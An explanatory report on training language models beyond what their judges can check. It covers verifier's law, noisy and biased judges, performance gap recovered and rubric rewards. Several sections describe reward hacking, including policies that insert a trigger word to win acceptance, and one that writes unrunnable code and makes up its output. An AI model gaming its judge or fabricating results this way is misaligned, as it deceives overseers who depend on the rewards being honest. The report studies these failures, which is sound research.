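# Training language models to exceed human performance on tasks whose outputs cannot be checked directly

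## What cannot be checked, and why training depends on checking

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Developers first train the model to predict a large amount of existing text. They then train it to carry out tasks, a stage called post-training, which requires some indication of which outputs are good. A program can often check a sum or a piece of software. No such program exists for a business plan or a research proposal, so people or other models have to judge the output, and they make mistakes. Developers who want a model to outperform people at such work therefore have to ask whether training on fallible judgments can make the model better than its judges.

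In this report, the *policy* is the model being trained, and the *judge* is the person or model whose scores or verdicts serve as the training signal. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, or the true quality of an output, whether or not anyone has access to it during training.

### From a judgement to a change in the weights

The first of two example tasks is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a competition-style mathematics problem whose answer is 400. The second is to write a memo advising a maker of commercial ovens whether to start selling in Brazil.

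The simplest way to train on either is imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning. An expert writes a solution or a memo, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to each token of the expert's text, given the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an expert text y₁ … y_T, training minimises −Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), where π is the policy's probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a per-token update. Quality is judged only when the expert is chosen. Nobody looks at what the policy writes, so it gets no credit for writing a memo that is better than the expert's.

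In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy makes its own attempts, and a score for each attempt determines how the weights change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human choices. For example, the policy writes two memos on Brazil and a consultant picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each memo a number r and sets the predicted probability that the consultant prefers memo A to memo B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If r_A is 1 higher than r_B, that probability is 73 per cent; if it is 2 higher, the probability is 88 per cent. The policy then writes new memos, the reward model scores them, and the update makes each memo, as a whole, more probable if its score is above average and less probable if it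 is below.

The consultant never sees most of the memos that shape the policy. The reward model extrapolates from the ones she did see. Lambert describes the resulting signal as at best a proxy, which the policy can over-optimise, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The same procedure would work to some extent on the mathematics problem, with a rater choosing whichever solution looked right.

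Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the consultant with a model. The model reads the two memos and written instructions about what a good memo contains, then picks the better memo or scores each one. The training update stays the same. The judging model's verdicts cost less than the consultant's, but the policy now learns from any mistakes that model makes about Brazil.

A few lines of code can check the mathematics problem without anyone's opinion, by comparing the policy's final answer with 400 and returning 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Kyars's *What is RLVR?* defines it as training on reward signals from things like checkable outcomes, executable feedback and formal validation. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and gets three right. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct attempt is 0.625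 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it. The update then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, however good the check is.

No comparable code can check the whole memo, but a program can check parts of it, by adding up the cost table and testing the links. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) counts testing links among the easy checks, because clicking on a web address shows whether the model invented it. But the page behind a working link may not support the claim, and a memo with correct sums and real sources can still recommend the wrong country to the oven maker.

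### Verifier's law

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to verify. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of such tasks and of others that are as hard or harder to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

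Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He defines "verifiable" by five properties, and the two running examples differ on nearly all of them.

| Property | Mathematics problem | Market-entry memo |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are | 400 is right, 399 is wrong | Competent advisers may disagree |
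| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Immediate, given the answer | Hours of expert reading, or years of sales figures |
| Scalable: many solutions checked at once | Limited only by computing power | Limited by the supply of experts |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks quality closely | Very close for the answer, less so for the reasoning behind it | A polished memo can hide bad advice |
| Continuous reward: many solutions are easy to rank | Right or wrong, though averages over many examples give a graded score | Raters can rank memos, but not reliably |

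These properties of a task can change. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easier. Once somebody has written an answer key or software tests, each check takes almost no effort. That is how competition mathematics became such good training material. A list of famous Dutch footballers would similarly help check answers to the request to name a Dutch footballer, but it would not settle every answer, because plenty of Dutch footballers are not famous.

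This law is loose. "Proportional" has no units here, and Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference. If researchers mostly build tests that are easy to score, the record of solved tests contains few of the cases where the law predicts slow progress. The mechanism is more persuasive than the track record, because when checks are fast, accurate and plentiful, training can take many steps, and each step carries a lot of information.

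Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability* by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argues that hand-written programs automated tasks people could specify, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate tasks people can verify, because a network can practise those. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Resetting is missing from Wei's list, and it matters for the memo because the oven maker enters Brazil only once. Even perfect sales data would not show how the company would have done by staying at home.

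Karpathy uses this to explain the "jagged" frontier of AI progress, with rapid gains in mathematics and code and slower ones in creative and strategic work. In his account, models must learn tasks that have no check through imitation, which he ranks as weaker, or through generalisation, with "fingers crossed". One of his examples of a verifiable quantity is the amount of time people spend watching videos. It is easy to measure and optimise, but it may have little to do with whether the videos are any good. A policy can raise its score by exploiting the difference between what is measured and what is wanted, which is known as reward hacking.

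Forecasters now treat tasks that are easy to check separately from those that are not. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on software engineering tasks that would take people years to decades. The forecast, made that same year, covered only tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little novel thinking.

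### Ways of being uncheckable

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides tasks by where a training signal could come from. An algorithm can score a game, and a person can watch a car and judge whether it is being driven "well". Designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network may be "beyond human scale", because no one person can take in enough of the situation to judge what the model did. This division is a useful start, but tasks lack a good signal for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

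Some outputs can be checked, but only with a lot of work. Following another person's data-processing code closely enough to trust it can take as long as rewriting it, and checking an essay with two hundred factual claims takes two hundred look-ups. Developers can do more of this checking by spending more money or finding cheaper checkers, so models will probably master these tasks well before tasks that are hard to check for other reasons.

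Other checks are slow. A forecast can be scored only once its resolution date arrives, and the memo's sales projections only once the sales figures are in. Christiano and colleagues give the example of judging economic policy by several years of growth, and note that such feedback is very slow to learn from. Developers can avoid part of the delay by training or testing a model on questions whose answers became known after its training data ended. This works for forecasts that resolve clearly, but much less well for a research agenda, because after two years experts may be no closer to agreeing on whether it was a good idea.

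Disagreement among experts is a different obstacle, since more time and money may not remove it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes *crisp* tasks from *fuzzy* ones. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ, as they do over what a research paper implies. "Fuzzy" has no settled meaning, though. *Benchmarking Real Work* applies it to any task that is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal was met. The bison diet task is fuzzy in this broader sense, though under the Institute's definition it is closer to a crisp task that is slow to check.

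Training can still work on a fuzzy task if people judge it reliably. Whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy question in the Institute's sense, because nobody can write down the criteria, yet people answer correctly almost every time. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same class. They reserve the term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* for one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly believed was the medium light waves travel through. A shared error like this is more awkward for training than open dispute, because developers can at least tell from disagreement that the labels are doubtful.

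Physics recovered through experiment and new theory, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of iteration has often corrected bad judgement. They worry more about arguments that rest on concepts no human reviewer has, or on patterns a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. In these cases, the judge cannot understand the argument well enough to evaluate it. The *verification gap* is the distance between what a model can produce and what its judges can reliably evaluate. It depends on the judge as much as on the task. A memo that baffles a student may be clear to a consultant with twenty years in Brazil, but the consultant can also become unable to check it if the model starts relying on analysis they cannot follow.

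Finally, a check may exist but be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. For example, testing a new drug on patients gives more direct feedback than testing it in a petri dish, but is less safe. Commercial skill can be trained in intermediate steps. An AI system can trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and an irresponsible company could even reward it for raising the company's own valuation. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, may have no feedback that is both reasonably direct and reasonably safe. Developers cannot correct a misaligned superintelligence by releasing it and adjusting its weights after it causes a catastrophe. How serious this problem is depends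 on how much the behaviour of today's models reveals about much stronger ones, which is disputed. Safe experiments on weaker systems are informative if capabilities grow smoothly, but may reveal little if there is a sharp break.

### When every attempt fails

A task can also look uncheckable for a reason unrelated to the task itself. One researcher gave the same assignment to twelve OpenAI models spanning three years of progress, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. Each model had to write code reproducing an experiment from the 2018 paper that proposed debate, a game in which two AI systems argue before a judge. The judge in the experiment is a small image classifier that sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels chosen by searching through possible moves. The researcher listed 14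 requirements for a correct program and counted how many were met in each of a model's three attempts.

Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, so judged by that alone, the ability seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo filled the hard parts with placeholder functions. One of o1's three attempts contained a real search tree and debate protocol. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made mistakes such as omitting a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

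The researcher concluded that in 2023 the task would have looked incompatible with verifiable rewards, because the attempts were so bad that a check could not have distinguished between them. As with the eight failed solutions, the update is zero when no attempt scores above the average. A finer check helps only if some attempts satisfy more of it than others.

One task and 36 attempts are weak evidence for a general trend. The task also had a published original, so a careful reader could have written much the same list of requirements years earlier. The experiment does show that a signal can be absent because the policy is weak, and that pass-or-fail impressions can hide steady improvement. It is much less relevant to proposals for new research, where nobody knows which requirements to list.

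### Three meanings of exceeding humans

Claims that a model has become "superhuman" at such work can mean quite different things, and they need different evidence.

A policy may exceed its demonstrators, for example by writing better memos than the mediocre consultants who wrote its training examples. Pure imitation is not designed to produce this result, since its objective rewards only resemblance to the examples. Reinforcement learning can produce it easily whenever the judge recognises a better memo than the demonstrators wrote.

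A policy may instead be better than the judge at doing the task. The judge can often still evaluate the work, because checking it is easier than doing it, as in Wei's examples. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a solution, and a layperson can tell whether a website works without being able to build one. A consultant may likewise see that a memo has found a tax problem she would have missed, and her verdict on the memo is sound even though she couldn't have written one as good.

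When the policy's output lies beyond the verification gap, the judge cannot evaluate it, and a favourable verdict is weak evidence of quality. The consultant may approve an excellent memo and a subtly ruinous one with equal confidence. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues wrote that there was no known way to learn tasks beyond human scale "much better than a human". Success in the first two senses does not show that this has changed, because in both somebody could still tell good work from bad.

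### Performance gap recovered

Experiments on imperfect judges need a way to express how much a training method achieved. A common one is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Bowkis and colleagues credit to work by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023 on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. It is the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that the method closes:

PGR = (method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

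The ceiling is the same model's score after training on ground truth. Suppose the ceiling is 90 per cent on some test, the weak judge who supplied the labels scores 60, and the model trained on those labels scores 75. With the judge's score as the floor, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 would mean that the model only matched its judge, and a negative PGR would mean that it did worse. A PGR of 1 would mean that training on the flawed labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

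An experimenter can also choose a different floor, such as the strong model before any such training, prompted with a few examples. If that model scores 70, the same result gives a PGR of (75 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 0.25. If the floor is random guessing at 50 per cent, the PGR is 0.625. Readers therefore need to know the floor to interpret a PGR, and a positive value shows that the policy beat the judge at the task only when the judge is the floor. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 62, a change of one percentage point in the method's score, which can easily be noise, moves PGR by 0.5.

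Computing a PGR also requires ground truth, both to train the ceiling model and to score the results. Every PGR therefore comes from a task whose outputs somebody could check, with the answers withheld from the method being tested.

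## When a model can learn past the errors of its judge

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts can end up more reliable than those verdicts, depending on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Some simple arithmetic shows why.

### Mistakes that average out

Suppose a judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, its expected reward is

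pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

Whenever t exceeds f, the expected reward rises with p until the policy is always right. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.5p. A policy that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.6 on average, one that is right 90 per cent of the time earns 0.75, and a perfect one earns 0.8. No policy can earn a higher expected reward than the perfect one, even though this judge wrongly rejects a fifth of the perfect policy's answers and is correct on only 75 per cent of an even mix of right and wrong answers.

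These numbers are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and 83.8 per cent of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

The same arithmetic applies to the training update. If a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets four right, the expected average reward is 0.55. The correct attempts score 0.25 above that on average, and the wrong ones 0.25 below. With a perfect judge, these distances would be 0.5, so the flawed judge pushes the policy in the right direction at half the strength. Any single verdict may push it the wrong way, but the mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of verdicts.

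Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the widely used algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same question. They write J for the difference t − f. In their simplest model, the share q of wrong answers changes during training at the rate

−ηJq²(1 − q)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out; if it is zero, nothing systematic happens; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. At J = 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge but ends in the same place. The rate is also zero when q is 1, as in the earlier case where all eight attempts failed.

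Their experiments, which trained a small Qwen model to write Python, showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning as J crossed zero. But real training stops after a limited number of steps. In results Gupta and Joshi collect from this work, policies trained at J = 0.3 scored 14.6 when most mistakes were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. More training might not close such a gap, because the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can keep the policy from becoming perfect.

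### Mistakes that the policy can learn

The calculation assumes that t and f are the same for every question and every way of answering it. Mistakes that fit this assumption are *random errors*, which the policy cannot learn to produce because they don't depend on what it does. It can learn *systematic errors*, which recur on recognisable questions or outputs.

Suppose the judge shares a popular misconception on a tenth of the questions, where it accepts the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and the correct one 10 per cent of the time. A perfect policy now earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A policy that repeats the misconception on that tenth and is right about everything else earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best-rewarded policy is therefore right on only 90 per cent of questions. Averaged over all questions, this judge still looks respectable because it accepts 73 per cent of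 correct answers and 36 per cent of wrong ones. For the oven maker's memo, a consultant who thinks a repealed tariff still applies would mark down every memo that got the tariff right.

A judge's weakness for a style can do more damage. Suppose the judge has no misconceptions but accepts any answer in a certain confident style 95 per cent of the time, correct or not. Correct answers in any other style still earn only 0.8, so the best-rewarded policy always writes in the confident style, and accuracy then has no effect on its reward. A developer could easily miss this weakness before training, because if only 1 per cent of the policy's wrong answers use the style at that point, the judge's overall false acceptance rate is 0.307 instead of 0.3.

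In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors like these into a judge. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program supplied the correct answers, so the researchers could track each model's true accuracy alongside its reward.

| Error built into the judge | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final level |
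| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, as the policy first drops the mark |
| Accepts wrong answers that are numerically close | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while a policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean judge. They also report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which makes sense because correct answers were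 accepted far more often than that.

False rejections did less harm because the policy could often find other correct answers that the judge would accept. For example, when the judge rejected correct answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

A judge's overall error rate was a poor guide to how much it damaged training. Egashira and colleagues found that a judge that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer could cause collapse, while one that accepted them evenly on both sides made more mistakes but caused only a plateau. A likely reason is that uneven acceptance rewards the policy for moving its answers away from the truth.

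### Experiments with noisy judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three software tests, and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures in every test result for all of the model's attempts at a problem. Without these reversals, the average test score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in training. With reversals up to 20 per cent of the time, the score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890, and at 30 per cent it was two points lower. It fell substantially at 40 per cent and above.

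This result closely matches the theory. Reversing a whole group of rewards with probability r multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2r, so it still points in the right direction as long as r is below one half. The size of the loss is less certain. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The researchers also varied the pattern of the mistakes while holding the noise at 10 per cent. Reversing whole groups left the policy's best score at 0.891, against 0.900 with clean rewards. Reversing individual test results independently lowered it to 0.854, probably because such errors scramble the ranking of attempts within a group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

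All this noise was redrawn each time the policy saw a problem, so there was no lasting blind spot to exploit. Real judges can have lasting blind spots, so Plesner and colleagues also tested two language models as judges, which read the policy's code and predicted which tests it would pass. With Qwen3 30B as the judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With the 4B model, which is smaller than the policy, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards rose. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not establish that it occurred, because there was only one run per judge and no close study of the outputs.

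Software tests could check those policies against the truth. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark and legal and financial questions from PRBench, which have no such check. Judges scored each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The researchers screened 52 models as judges, chose 12 for training experiments, and graded the trained policies with three frontier models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

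Judges that agreed more with the frontier models did not reliably train better policies. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an agreement score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.76. Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, but training it on its own verdicts made it worse than before. Training with a very weak judge, LFM2 24B (agreement score 0.54), made the smallest policy much worse than it was at the start. Across all three fields, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced 95 per cent of the improvement achieved with the best judge tested, at about 1 per cent of the frontier models' grading cost.

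This is useful evidence about cost, but weaker evidence about whether a model can learn past its judge's errors. The final graders were also language models, so a policy that learned a mistake they share would score well with them. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitable biases or run the controlled repeats needed to separate the judge's effect from chance.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied a more persistent kind of error. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and for up to 90 per cent of the questions they replaced the correct answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. On those questions, the answer key always marks the correct answer as wrong, much like the judge with a misconception.

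Most models did nearly as well on new questions when up to 30 per cent of the answer key was wrong as they did with a correct key. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even when 70 per cent of the key was wrong. Llama models did noticeably worse in those subjects once half the key was wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Qwen's result is consistent with the misconception example because the researchers tested the policies on new questions. On the training questions, a policy that fitted a 70 per cent wrong key perfectly would be right only 30 per cent of the time. Wrong answers scattered over unrelated problems may have little in common that the policy could apply to new questions, whereas correct answers share methods that work elsewhere. A misconception about a whole topic would carry over much more easily.

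Llama earned almost the same training reward however much of the answer key was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Its reasoning on mathematics problems also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did. To test whether this was the cause, Rahman and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on 52 billion tokens of extra mathematical text, then trained it to imitate worked reasoning. It could then learn from a key that was 70 per cent wrong. The gains were only modest when the extra text was followed by training on final solutions alone. These results suggest that a policy's ability to learn despite a judge's errors depends heavily on what it learned before training with that judge.

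### A dissent about wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier research overstated how robust training is to noisy data. They examined a dataset of supposedly wrong mathematics answers and found that at least 16 per cent were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

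After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were all wrong. It scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. Several algorithms meant to compensate for noise did no better than ordinary GRPO.

They found similar losses from human mistakes. In a sample of 600 questions paired with database queries, 62 per cent contained errors. Five models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on a corrected version.

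Gupta and Joshi explain much of the conflict by distinguishing kinds of noise. The coding experiments used fresh random reversals, while Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong answers based on the model's own mistakes. That explanation is incomplete, because Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes and still found Qwen robust. Part of the remaining difference comes from which comparison each group emphasises. Zhu and Kang measure how much worse the model does than with clean data, whereas Rahman and colleagues stress that it still improves on its starting point, and both can be true of the same training run.

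Random noise can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30 per cent of questions were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

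### Improvement from random rewards

Qwen's robustness may have little to do with the judge. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. Such a judge has t equal to f, so J is zero and the policy should learn nothing. Yet the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random and incorrect rewards usually did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse.

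The proposed explanation starts with a habit Qwen already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run any of it. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those without. During training on random rewards, the share with code rose above 90 per cent. Making the model begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, which shows that much of the ability was already there. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

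Random rewards could strengthen this habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent either way, a token with probability 0.1 has an upper limit of 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which never affects it because no probability can exceed 1. Random pushes up and down then fail to cancel, and the policy drifts towards what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose consistently, though individual runs still drifted up or down.

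Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the effect to test problems in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60 per cent in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that random and other uninformative rewards helped much less on competition problems written after the models' training data ended. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead challenges the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

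The explanations all attribute the gain to the model, and a recent experiment directly supports this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved at different points in its original training. Both learned from the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. After training on one set of attempts, one version gained an average of 4.5 percentage points and the other 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The rewards contained no information about correctness and the training material was the same, so the difference must come from what was already in each version's weights.

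A policy can therefore improve under a bad judge, and perhaps even surpass it, without learning anything new from its verdicts. Training may only make the policy use an existing ability more often, which can still be valuable. Zhu and Kang found a sign of this when they gave models several tries at each problem. The policy trained on wrong answers beat the original model when each had one try, but solved fewer problems when each had more. Training had made some existing solutions more likely and lost others.

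This possibility weakens much of the evidence on noisy rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A convincing experiment needs a second policy trained on random rewards to show how much the judge added. It also needs other model families and test questions written after the models' training data ended.

### What to measure on a judge

Before training, a developer can have experts carefully check a sample of the policy's own outputs and compare their conclusions with the judge's. The share of bad outputs that the judge accepts estimates f, and the share of good ones that it rejects estimates 1 − t. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these two kinds of mistake, which carry different risks. Even with a sample of 200 bad outputs, an f of about 0.3 can be estimated only to within about six percentage points.

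The developer should then look for clusters of errors by splitting the sample by topic, difficulty and style. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest. The average error rate would have hidden how little a model could learn from the judge about the hard problems. Adding judges may not help, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In another study, the votes of nine frontier models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

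A random sample will rarely contain a style that the policy has only just started using, so the developer also has to search for the judge's weaknesses. Useful probes include empty answers, confident nonsense and polished memos with a deliberate error in the reasoning. When researchers gave judges single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:", GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 per cent of the time on average and Llama-3-70B 80.6 per cent.

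These measurements go out of date as the policy changes. One judge in the survey accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but 83 per cent of those from a stronger one. If that judge accepted 80 per cent of correct answers from both, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and training would begin to favour wrong answers. The study compared separate models rather than following one policy through training, but its results are a good reason to repeat the expert check as training proceeds. The check also becomes harder, because the experts need to spot errors in the stronger policy's work that the judge misses.

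## Training directly on scores from people, models and rubrics

When no program can check an output, developers usually train on a judge's scores and try to stop before the judge's errors outweigh its accurate scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and RLAIF as still the predominant methods for training on such tasks. These methods have produced models whose writing people prefer to the human demonstrators' writing, but also models that earn top scores for outputs readers would not want.

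### The usual procedure

A developer who wants better memos on entering foreign markets collects many such requests, then decides how the judge will recognise a good memo. Consultants can compare pairs of memos, or they can write a rubric for each request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the common way of turning a rubric into a reward. The judge decides whether the memo meets each criterion k, which has weight w_k, and the reward is

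r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

where z_k is 1 if the memo meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose the rubric for the oven maker gives 5 points for the correct import duty, 3 for local competitors' prices and 2 for a clear recommendation, and deducts 4 for an invented source. A memo that gets the duty and the prices right but invents a source earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 0.4. If the memo also contains a shrewd observation about Brazilian bakeries, it earns nothing extra, because no criterion covers it.

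The developer then prompts an existing model to act as the judge or trains one on the collected judgments. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on about 164,000 scored responses. Before using a judge, researchers often compare its verdicts with a small set of human labels. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, the judge agreed with people on 89 per cent of verdicts about quality, 83 per cent about faithfulness and 81 per cent about usefulness. That comparison used 100 reference examples and did not include outputs from a policy trained against the judge.

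The judge's scores then serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs. Their reasoning judges required another 32 GPUs.

Developers have no formula for when to stop training, so they save copies of the policy along the way and keep the one that does best on prompts outside the training set. But if the judge used in training also scores the copies, the latest one will usually look best, so developers need evidence from another source, such as people or a stronger model.

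### Choosing a judge

A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, takes little computing power to run and can register small differences, but it gives no reasons that a developer could inspect. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before giving a score. This takes far more computing power, but in tests by Liu and colleagues it usually made an untrained judge agree more closely with a stronger model's verdicts.

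Writing out a verdict can also create new weaknesses, and neither judges that do this nor models that only classify answers are safer in every setting. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which simple patterns fooled text-generating judges in up to 77.9 per cent of cases, while the classifiers resisted them well.

Pairwise judges choose the better of two answers. Reimers (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, studied whether to rank documents by comparisons or by grades. Grades had a common scale across searches but were too coarse to separate similar documents. Comparisons could separate them, but the resulting scores had no common scale. Using a set of yes-or-no criteria to put the comparisons on a common scale raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The missing scale matters less in training, where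 each answer competes only with others to the same prompt. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem there, since eight answers make 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored answers singly.

Rubrics let experts state their standards once and let developers see which criterion an answer failed. The way each criterion is scored affects training in ways that the judge's accuracy does not predict. Zhang and colleagues trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, comparing true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better average results in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the more capable judge, although that judge's ratings were usually less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. Ratings also produced fewer ties, and a group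 of answers with tied scores provides no training signal.

The same researchers found that judges usually trained better policies when they gave their verdict before explaining it. A weak judge that explains first may be misled by its own explanation. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and another language model graded the final results.

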